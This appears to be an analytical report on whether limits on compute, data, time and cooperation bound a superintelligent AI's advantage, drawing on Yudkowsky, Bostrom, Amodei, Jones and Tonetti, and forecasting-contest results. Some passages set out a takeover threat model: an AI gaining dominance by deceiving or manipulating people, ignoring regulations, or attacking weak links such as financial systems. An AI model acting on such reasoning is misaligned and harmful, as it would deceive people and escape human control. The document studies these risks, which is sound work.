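# Whether resource limits bound the advantage of greater intelligence

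## The claim to be judged and the terms it needs

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have long disagreed about how much a very intelligent machine could do with limited resources. A more intelligent agent gets more out of the resources it has, but it still needs computing power, energy, materials, data, time and other people's cooperation. Some writers expect a system far more intelligent than any human to overcome shortages of these quickly and take control from everyone else. Others expect the shortages to limit what it can do, or at least to slow it down enough for people to respond. The disagreement depends on the distinction between how well an agent chooses and how much it has to work with.

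### Intelligence and resources

In *Aiming at the Target* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, described intelligence as a kind of marksmanship. If all possible outcomes form a disc, with the ones an agent likes best at the centre, then the more intelligent Yudkowsky believes the agent to be, the closer to the centre he expects the result to land. An intelligent agent may still lose to a powerful enemy, but less badly. A reader objected that money and good connections would also improve a person's aim, and asked how this described intelligence rather than power.

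Another commenter answered by distinguishing intelligence from power. If two different programs have the same resources, the better one gets more done in less time or reaches a better outcome. That difference is intelligence, which the commenter called "cleverness of source code". If the same program runs twice, with more resources the second time, the second run does better because it has more power. The commenter thought that a really clever agent could beat a stupid one despite a ludicrous handicap in resources, and also that a stupid agent with powerful nanotechnology would beat a clever one with human servants. Both can be true, but the commenter didn't explain how to tell how much cleverness makes up for a given disadvantage in resources.

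Here, *intelligence* means how well an agent chooses actions, plans and experiments, given fixed resources and information. *Resources* are everything an agent uses other than its skill at choosing, including machines, materials, money, data, time and the cooperation of others. A *capability advantage* is how much more one agent achieves than another when the task and each agent's resources are specified.

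F(I, R) denotes what an agent with intelligence I and resources R achieves on some task. The commenter's comparisons vary I and R one at a time, but both differ in a real contest between a new AI system and the rest of the world. As an illustration, if F were simply I times R, a system ten times as intelligent as its rivals, with a thousandth of their resources, would achieve a hundredth of what they achieve. With a fifth of their resources, it would achieve twice as much as they do. A different F would give different answers, and most of the dispute is about the shape of F.

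I is awkward to quantify. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested taking the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent reached and expressing it in bits, so that 20 bits means hitting a target of about one in a million. He then divided that number by the resources used. A commenter noted that without some such correction, the "best" method would usually be to try every possibility in turn.

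Dividing bits by operations is a crude correction, as Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations, but the 80-bit target is 2^40 (roughly a trillion) times rarer than the 40-bit one, so the second mind may well have the better design. He settled for a ranking in which one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. Even a ranking can fail, because one mind may do better on a small computer and the other on a large one. The economist Robin Hanson preferred a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output, in which intelligence would be one factor among many.

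A person's brain has a fixed size, but the same program can run on one chip or on a million. Under the definition above, the extra computing power, or *compute*, counts as a resource. *Superintelligence* usually means a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whether that performance comes mainly from good design or from an enormous data centre. Even if a system is superintelligent when it runs on vast hardware, it may not be as formidable after escaping to a few rented machines.

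If intelligence is defined more loosely, as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, as the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) observes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. That definition makes "the more intelligent agent gets its way" true by stipulation, so we learn nothing about AI from the claim.

### The argument for rapid dominance

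*Dominance* is a position in which one agent, or a group acting together, can get its way against all others combined. The argument that a superintelligent system would soon reach it has this form:

1. AI systems become far more intelligent than people.
2. With equal resources, that difference gives an AI system a large capability advantage.
3. The system uses its advantage to win further resources before others can respond.
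4. Therefore the system reaches dominance.

Its defenders emphasize different steps. The classic source for premise 1 is the mathematician I. J. Good (1966), who reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's passage, which David Thorstad (2024) quotes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, supports only that premise. Whether the process is self-reinforcing depends on how much further intelligence each gain in intelligence produces, which Yudkowsky identified as the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

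Nick Bostrom's version (2014) is mostly about speed, and so bears on premise 3. In one of his growth models, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Few institutions could organise a response in the roughly three days between those last two points. Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it happens within minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it takes months or years, and he thinks one or the other highly likely. By the end of the takeoff, machines could make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the growth assumptions, points out that the timing depends heavily on them. If intelligence doubled every two years, the thousandfold rise would take twenty years, and at 2 per cent growth a year it would take almost 350.

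Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend premises 2 and 3 in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* (2025), a page on the website for their book on superintelligence. They point out that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. Even if matching each neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, which is a generous allowance, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person and do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. They present this as what physics permits, and add that superiority on just one or two dimensions might be enough, since small advantages compound.

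Yudkowsky and Soares give the historical example of the Spanish conquistadors, who turned modest leads in science, technology and planning into rule over other peoples. The example fits premise 3 better than premise 2, because ships and steel are resources on the definitions used here, and the two writers themselves stress that both sides had much the same brains. It illustrates how a practical advantage can grow into dominance, but it is weak evidence about how large a practical advantage superior intelligence gives. They could fairly answer that earlier thinking produced the ships and steel, but that took generations and the cooperation of a great many people.

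Premise 2 also doesn't establish premise 3, because it compares agents with *equal* resources, and a new AI system would probably start with far less than the rest of the world combined. Premise 3 follows only if the advantage of greater intelligence is large enough to outweigh that shortfall, or if the system gains resources so much faster than its rivals that it catches up before they act. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an early lead could grow this way in a series of blog posts that began in 2008.

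### Ceiling, diminishing returns and delay

People who reject the argument often say that intelligence "runs into limits", which can mean three things. On a task with a *hard ceiling*, no amount of intelligence gets an agent past a certain level of performance. With *diminishing returns*, more intelligence always helps, but each further step helps proportionally less. With *delay*, the full benefit still arrives, but later.

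The table gives an invented example. Resources stay fixed, every agent starts at 10 units of output, and intelligence doubles from row to row. No agreed scale defines a doubling of intelligence, so the first column is just an index. The ceiling is 40 units. Diminishing returns here means each doubling adds 10 units. The delay lasts two years.

| Intelligence | No limit | Hard ceiling | Diminishing returns | Delay, years 1–2 | Delay, from year 3 |
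|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| 16 | 160 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 160 |
| 32 | 320 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 320 |

The ceiling makes no difference up to an index of 4, so steady progress so far is no evidence against a ceiling. Diminishing returns appear more limiting than the ceiling at an index of 4, but less limiting at 16. Delay appears to be the strictest limit for two years, after which its effect disappears.

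The clearest case for real ceilings comes from Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). They study chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. After about ten days, simulations forecast it worse than a guess from historical climate records. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Halving the error in the first measurement then adds one day of useful forecast, a thousandfold improvement adds about ten days, and a millionfold improvement adds only about twenty, so the returns diminish steeply. Quantum uncertainty also sets a smallest possible starting error, which puts a ceiling on how far ahead any forecaster can predict.

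This caps the task and leaves open where people now stand beneath the cap. One commenter on the essay complained that it merged two questions, and imagined an AI able to do the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each running at a hundred times human speed. Such a system would not be omniscient. It would still be far above humanity. (The AI researcher François Chollet places a bound on intelligence itself, which he treats as a ratio at which a system converts experience into skill.)

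Thorstad cites research as an example of diminishing returns. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He compares this to fishing in a pond after someone has taken the easy fish. But these figures measure what extra money bought from researchers who were presumably about as clever in one decade as in another, so we can't tell from them what cleverer researchers would have found with the same money.

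Returns to intelligence can also be low on one task and high in a contest. Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that arguments from diminishing returns leave out the extra resources an AI might acquire and the nonlinear payoff of small advantages. For example, a player who wins 55 per cent of independent rounds wins a best-of-101 match about 84 per cent of the time, and a best-of-1,001 match about 99.9 per cent of the time. Over enough rounds, a slight edge in each makes victory nearly certain, provided the opponent doesn't improve.

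Each kind of limit also affects a different part of the argument. A ceiling counts against premise 2, but only for tasks that have a ceiling and where people are already near it. Diminishing returns shrink the advantage in premise 2, and if they also apply to AI research, they weaken premise 1 too. Delay weakens neither premise and bears only on the words "before others can respond" in premise 3. If a factory takes two years to build, the AI must wait two years for it, but whether that protects anyone depends on what others do in that time.

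### What a test has to fix

The claim that "a superintelligence would win" can be judged only once the task is specified. Patel argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading examples because their designers built them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He thinks political power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Even a small change in the task can matter, because it may be possible to control outcomes well even when prediction is tightly limited. A commenter replied to Heninger and Johnson that people cope with the weather largely by finding ways to handle whatever comes. Similarly, an expert pinball player keeps the ball where she can still control it and avoids the chaotic parts of the table.

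The opponent matters just as much, because outperforming one expert is a much weaker achievement than outperforming a large company. Dominance means prevailing against everybody at once, including people who have AI systems of their own. The period matters because some inputs don't speed up when thinking does. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a biologist still has to wait a week for a culture that takes a week to grow, so its advantage over an afternoon may be very different from its advantage over a decade.

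Resources are the hardest thing to hold constant, because they have no natural unit. One commenter on *Aiming at the Target* asked who is better equipped, a new superintelligent AI that can only talk to people or a person with a stock of powerful weapons, and concluded that it depends on the context and on how intelligent each is. Market prices give a common unit, but Yudkowsky noted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that someone has to set the values, and a more capable agent might value the same goods differently. Knowledge raises a similar problem. A commenter on *Optimization* thought he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle on a desert island.

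Suppose an AI system and the best available human team each start with $100 million, the same public information and the same access to suppliers, and the human team may use any AI tools on the market. One testable claim would be a prediction of which has the larger share of a named industry after five years, and by what factor. Starting the AI with $1 million and the humans with $10 billion would make it a different claim, as would shortening the period to five weeks.

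## Finding which input limits the result

Suppose the AI system and the human team, with $100 million each, are competing to develop a new drug. Both need good ideas, cells, animals, laboratory equipment, trial volunteers, a regulator's permission and several years. The *bottleneck* is the input whose shortage holds back the result. One way to find it is to imagine doubling each input in turn while keeping the rest fixed. If doubling the good ideas would finish the drug a week sooner, and doubling the volunteers would finish it a year sooner, then volunteers are the bottleneck. Greater intelligence gives a large advantage here only if the more intelligent competitor finds a way to develop the drug with fewer volunteers.

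Economists call the extra output from a little more of one input its marginal return. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives this example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thinks people should similarly ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period.

### What would limit a very intelligent system

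Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He doubts it would transform the world within days, but he also rejects the view that it would add very little. He expects its effect to vary by task and lists five things that could limit it.

One limiting input is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each result determines what to try next. A project may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. A second is data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei isn't sure that a superintelligence would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. A third limit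 is intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems like the weather. A fourth is human constraints, including laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. The fifth is physical laws, which limit things such as the speed of travel and the energy needed to erase a bit of information.

When Amodei counts human constraints as a limit, he assumes an AI that doesn't want to break laws or hurt people, but the argument for rapid dominance concerns a system that might not care about either. Such a system could ignore trial regulations, which only slow down companies that seek approval to sell a drug. It would still need people's cooperation for any physical work that robots couldn't do, and would have to get it by paying, persuading or deceiving them.

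Most of these limits loosen with time. Intelligence might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or improve the science enough to make human trials smaller. Amodei expects the other inputs to restrict a very intelligent system heavily at first. He expects the system to find ways round more and more of these limits, although physical laws will still apply.

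He guesses that powerful AI could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in a single year, because too many experiments would have to work first time. As evidence that ideas are often the scarce input, he points out that a few researchers make many of the big discoveries, and that scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The CRISPR delay is good evidence that somebody could have had one valuable idea sooner, but weaker evidence that hundreds more remain to be found, because it is much easier to see which idea was missing after someone has had it.

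Other readers think Amodei gives the bottlenecks too much weight. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, didn't see how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get round most of them. This is a fair reply to someone who calls a bottleneck permanent, but anyone who predicts *quick* dominance also has to say how long it would take to get round the bottleneck.

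### Work that can't be sped up

Amdahl's law comes from a four-page paper of 1967 about computers that run many processors in parallel. If a share *f* of the work can't go any faster, and everything else goes *k* times faster, then

total speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

If a fraction *f* of a job stays as it is and the rest goes *k* times faster, the speedup of the whole job approaches 1/*f* as *k* grows. *AI's most important number has never been measured* gives the example of a job in which a quarter stays as it is, so the whole can go at most four times faster.

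Suppose a hypothetical drug project lasts ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent waiting for experiments and trials. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster would do the four years of thinking in about three and a half hours. The project would still take six years, so it would go only 1.67 times faster.

However, this calculation assumes that the faster thinker runs the same experiments. Suppose the six years consist of twelve six-month rounds, and a better scientist can design experiments that reach the same answer in three. The project then takes eighteen months, which is nearly seven times faster than before and four times the speedup that 1/f seemed to allow. Amdahl's law still holds, but *f* described how people did the work. People may also have taken some slow steps only because thinking of a way around them would have taken too long, and a system that thinks much faster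 might skip those steps. Anyone who uses Amdahl's law to argue that a superintelligence's speedup is limited has to estimate *f* for the way the superintelligence would do the task.

Amodei invoked the law in May 2026 when discussing white-collar jobs (Fortune, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans quotes his version in *The Last Ten Per Cent*: "If you automate 90 percent of the job, then everyone does the 10 percent". If everyone who did the whole job moves to the remaining tenth, together they can do up to ten times as much work. To go beyond that, machines have to take over part of the last tenth.

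### How easily intelligence replaces other inputs

Economists use a more general formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aI^p + (1 − a)K^p]^(1/p), with p = (s − 1)/s

Y is output, I is intelligence, K is the quantity of other resources, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. The *elasticity of substitution*, s, measures how easily one input replaces another. If intelligence becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to other resources, a producer minimising costs will raise the ratio of intelligence to other resources by s per cent. At s = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At s = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as s approaches 1 it approaches I^a × K^(1−a).

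Let a = 0.5 and K = 1. An agent with I = 1 then produces 1 for any value of s. If intelligence (I) rises to 100 and s is 0.5, then p is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1), or about 1.98. If s is 2 instead, then p is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or 30.25.

| s | Output at I = 10 | Output at I = 100 | Output at I = 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
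| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 32.3 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | 2,550 | none |

Whenever s is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling. With s = 0.5 and I = 100, doubling intelligence again adds half a per cent to output, while doubling K almost doubles it. But at s = 0.9 the ceiling is 512, too far off to matter for most purposes. It isn't enough to show that intelligence and resources need each other. The ceiling is low only if s is well below 1. (Amdahl's law is the same formula at s = 0.5, with 1 − a in place of *f*.)

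Suppose an AI system has an intelligence of 100 but resources of only 0.01, while the rest of the world has 1 of each and so produces 1. At s = 0.5, the AI system produces 0.02, one-fiftieth of the world's output. At s = 1, both produce 1. At s = 2, the AI system produces 25.5. Two people could therefore agree on the system's intelligence and resources but expect opposite results because they assume different values of s.

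Experts seem to disagree in roughly this way. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about those effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI would progress. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, treat s as the centre of the dispute. Their model separates "intelligence" work, which people or machines can do remotely, from physical work. If the two complement each other, extra intelligence soon adds almost nothing, however fast AI grows, but output can keep rising if they are good substitutes. In education, one of their examples, better teaching materials help, but pupils still need a teacher and a classroom.

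Kording and Marinescu borrow their value of s for intelligence and physical work from estimates for labour and capital in manufacturing; they haven't measured it. Any measurement would also depend on how one scales I. So the formula is most useful for identifying what someone is assuming, and we can't use it to determine who is right.

### A week and a decade

The same task can have a low s over a week and a high one over a decade. In a week, a brilliant new laboratory director can do little except use the existing incubators and procedures in a better order. Over ten years, the director can develop a method that needs no incubators. Kording and Marinescu suggest that technology may keep turning physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise s over time.

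Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which production needs many different tasks, and a firm can use either people or machines for each. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, so the output of one task is a poor replacement for the output of another. If firms can't change which tasks they give to machines, the elasticity between labour and machinery as a whole is also 0.3. If firms can move tasks from people to machines, it is higher, even though the elasticity between tasks is still 0.3.

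A decade also gives an agent time to acquire more K. At s = 0.5, quadrupling K raises the ceiling from 2 to 8 without changing s. It helps to distinguish acquiring K from changing s because rivals and governments may be able to stop an agent from buying land or equipment, but they will find it harder to stop it from thinking of a method that needs less of both.

### Weak links in the economy

The economic models most often used against predictions of explosive growth assume that s is below 1. In Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economy needs a range of goods that are poor substitutes for one another. Machines make some of them and people make the rest. As machines accumulate, the automated goods become plentiful and their price falls. People don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so these goods take a shrinking share of total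 spending, as food has. Growth depends more and more on the goods machines still can't make, which are, in the paper's words, "essential and yet hard to improve". If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the economy can grow at a steady rate even as it approaches complete automation.

Charles Jones, one of the three, has since tried to put numbers on this with Tonetti. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share *c* of all costs, output grows by a factor of

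(1 / (1 − c))^(s/(1 − s))

At s = 0.5, the formula gives Amdahl's ceiling again. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent. Cognitive work is an estimated third of the economy, so making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by a little under a fifth at s = 0.3, raise it by half at s = 0.5, and more than triple it at s = 0.75. Jones gives a similar illustration in a 2026 journal article. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary by the journal's managing editor, replacing all cognitive labour would raise output by 19 per cent even if it made up half of all inputs. The formula gives that figure at s = 0.2, but at s = 0.5 the same change would double output.

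Jones and Tonetti choose a low s for two main reasons. First, most published estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital are between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. Second, a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing power replaced other inputs easily, firms would have shifted so much work to it that its share of income would have risen. Instead, that share peaked at about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 per cent.

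That is evidence about computers that needed people to tell them what to do. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer inverts matrices very quickly, but humans still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Advanced AI might take over those decisions, in which case the history of computers would be a poor guide to its effects.

A low s also imposes a ceiling only as long as there are some tasks machines cannot do. Jones and Tonetti model the spread of automation, including to research, with s at 0.3 throughout. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The model no longer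 describes anything real when income is infinite, but its results clearly point to faster growth as automation spreads.

The difference between these scenarios depends partly on an uncertain measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked an OpenAI research tool to judge which tasks machines were doing in each decade. From its answers, they calculate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

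AI optimists mostly object to the timing. Bayesian Investor, replying to the paper in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and growth to reach at least 30 per cent by 2040 as a result. The fastest scenario in the version of the paper discussed in that reply reaches 13 per cent. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes weak links.

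These figures all concern national output, which is a poor measure of some things a hostile system might want to do. Jones says weak links may slow down the benefits of AI and speed up the risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. For example, someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The production function is similarly lopsided. At s = 0.5, starting from 1 of each input, increasing one input a hundredfold doesn't quite double output, but cutting it to a hundredth destroys 98 per cent of output. So a bottleneck that would hold back a system trying to build a new industry might also be an effective target for a system attacking an existing one.

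### Why daily life has changed so little

In a July 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith discussed the gap between what AI can do and what it has changed. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, but employment in long-distance trucking was slightly higher than a decade earlier. Smith thought machines were already smarter than people, yet most people still commuted, sat in front of a screen and collected a salary, much as before. He thought many in the technology industry found this surprising because they were used to seeing intelligence as the source of all value, when it may be "one production factor among many".

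Smith described recent American productivity growth as fairly robust but nothing amazing. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet, so "nothing amazing" is what one would expect from an important new technology in its early years. Such growth doesn't show whether AI has met a ceiling or only a delay. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, lasting effects of the current generation of AI would probably take years to appear in output or productivity data, as happened with earlier technologies. Slow growth over such a short period is therefore weak evidence for a low s.

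Smith expects large gains anyway, for three reasons, none of which requires AI to be much smarter than a person. The most obvious is that people can copy AI. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, but anyone with enough money can build another data centre and run more AI, or build robots for physical work. Under the definitions used here, this is an increase in resources, and its speed depends on how fast people can build the machines.

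Smith also thinks AI could spread knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. He argues that no single employee knows how to make them, because the skill consists of a vast number of small tricks known to different people. Refining rare earths is similar, which is one reason other countries can't quickly match China. If workers wore cameras and sensors, AI could combine the recordings, suggest small changes and learn from the results. This would relieve a shortage of data, but a factory would still have to try each change and wait to see if it worked.

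Smith's most speculative reason is that the world may contain many regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but aren't chaotic. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human conversation with little success, and then language models learned to converse without anyone finding the rules. If plasmas, turbulence or economies also work like this, some of the complexity that now looks intrinsic only reflects the limits of human understanding. Language is a favourable example, though, because people had already written an enormous amount of text for the models to learn from. An economy runs only once, so a shortage of data could still limit what a machine learns about it, however good the machine is at finding patterns.

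## Finding how much improvement the task leaves open

An agent can have all the data, money and machines it wants and still gain little from being more intelligent, because the task leaves little to gain. The *headroom* in a task is

headroom = best possible score − best score people get now

Headroom can be small because a task is easy or because its outcome is unpredictable. An attentive ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so greater intelligence can't improve on that. On a fair roulette wheel, even a superintelligence would do no better than chance if it had to bet before the spin. Between these extremes, people can measure their own score but usually have to guess the best possible one, and most disputes about headroom are about that guess.

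### A scale with a top

The computer scientist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked what an explosion of intelligence could mean if intelligence has a maximum. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives every agent a score between 0 and 1:

score = sum over all environments of (weight of the environment × the agent's expected performance in it)

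The score gives more weight to simpler environments. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, although no computer could run it. The score reflects whatever computing power an agent has, so it mixes intelligence with resources, as this report defines them.

Whether a maximum rules out an intelligence explosion can depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Hutter considers an imaginary world that contains only chess. A program could play perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game, but this takes far too much computing, so programs can only get closer to perfect play. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and the best program's intelligence, I, rises steadily towards 1. Nothing explodes on that scale. But if we measure the same program by 1/(1 − I), it scores 10 when I is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, and the score goes to infinity as I approaches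 1, even though the games are identical. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible for chess, and adds that the real world is vastly richer than chess, perhaps without limit.

The advantage of greater intelligence depends on how far people are below the maximum, and Hutter considers whether they are already close to it. Behaviour that looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible once someone identified the goal behind it. He doubts that people are near the maximum, but can't rule it out. If they were, more advanced machines would differ from them only in speed and information, and people could record what the machines did, replay it slowly and follow it.

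Hutter suggests that even among agents that are all close to the maximum, a tiny lead could determine which of them survives or holds power. A slight edge is similarly decisive in a match of many rounds.

### Chollet's rounder ball

François Chollet made a similar claim about people in posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion reproduces. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly spherical, further work makes little difference. Chollet accepts that clever individuals haven't quite reached the bound, and that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can mostly get the same benefits from external tools.

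Suppose a bright person learns a skill from 100 examples. If an ideal learner would need 80, no machine can learn it much more efficiently than the person does. If an ideal learner would need two, there is room for a fiftyfold improvement. The comparison to a nearly round ball fits only the first case and isn't evidence for it. A limit on learning efficiency also doesn't limit how much a machine can learn in total. A machine that learns no more efficiently than a person, but from a million times as much experience, may acquire skills that no person has time to learn.

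In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, but considers the post mostly wrong. Noah Smith objects to the part about tools. He argues that even a well-equipped group of people might miss what he calls "cloud laws", which no individual can grasp or explain to the others.

Smith himself had suggested a year earlier that people might be close to the maximum at a few things, such as drawing conclusions from sparse data. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but he would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. That might be because there is little room to get better at choosing lunch. It might also be because Tao has practised mathematics for decades and nobody trains to choose restaurants, or because a listener can't tell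 excellent lunch advice from good advice.

### Error that no forecaster can remove

Forecasting is a task for which part of the ceiling can be written down. Contests often score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Let p be the chance of the event given all the available information, and f the forecaster's stated probability. Then

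expected squared error = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

A better forecaster can eliminate the second term, but the first, *irreducible error*, remains however good the forecaster is. If the true probability p is 30 per cent and an expert says 40 per cent, the expert's expected error is 0.21 + 0.01, or 0.22. A perfect forecaster would get 0.21, which is less than 5 per cent better. The same improvement looks much larger when measured as profit. If a betting market also put the chance at 40 per cent, the perfect forecaster could bet against the event and expect a profit of about 17 per cent on the stake.

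Irreducible error depends on the information available. Suppose that half of the events in this example have a 10 per cent chance and half a 50 per cent chance, and that a new opinion poll would show which are which. The average chance is still 30 per cent, but the poll would reduce the lowest achievable error from 0.21 to 0.17. An agent that can commission the poll, or realise that some public record already contains the same clue, may therefore lower an error that everyone else took to be fixed. Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, argues that a smarter reasoner fills in the space between known facts but doesn't produce new ones, which is true only of a reasoner that can't gather new information.

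Chaos sets a stricter limit, because the missing information may be too fine for any instrument to measure. The weather forecast whose error doubles daily is one case of a general rule. If the error doubles every d days, the forecast stays useful for about

T = d × log₂(largest tolerable error / error in the first measurement)

A more intelligent forecaster can improve the equations and the calculation. But if two states of the atmosphere look the same to every instrument and lead to different weather two weeks later, even a forecaster who calculates both outcomes perfectly can't tell which will happen. The forecaster can still learn the odds, just as climate records give the odds of rain in June, unless the odds shift unpredictably.

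Controlling a system, as the pinball player does, can be much easier than predicting it, because control needs only frequent small corrections. If errors double daily, an agent that measures to one part in a thousand will be wrong by two parts in a thousand a day later. If it measures again and gives the system a small push each day, it can keep the error at that level for 30 days or for years. If it can no longer measure or correct the system, the error fills the whole range in ten days. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

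This kind of control requires sensors, access and a means of intervening, all of which are resources, and a rival that reacts quickly can counteract it. Such control also matters for manipulation. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, so even a superintelligence might be unable to predict what a person will do weeks after a conversation, but it might not need to if it could keep talking to that person.

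### A prediction about forecasting

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They believe that many real-world tasks have high irreducible error and that people already perform near the limit on them. They think there are few real-world tasks on which human limitations are so severe that AI can far surpass people, as it did in chess.

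The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a draw:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
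| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead grew until the middle of 2025 but had almost vanished by the following spring. The summer gap of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The small change since spring could also easily be luck. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

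Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. Each season's Cup has about fifty questions, such as who will win the Nepali elections. In the spring of 2026, people took the top two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. Agence France-Presse reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second, the first time an AI had won. But with only about fifty questions, luck can greatly affect the rankings, and the more bots enter, the more likely one of them is to get lucky.

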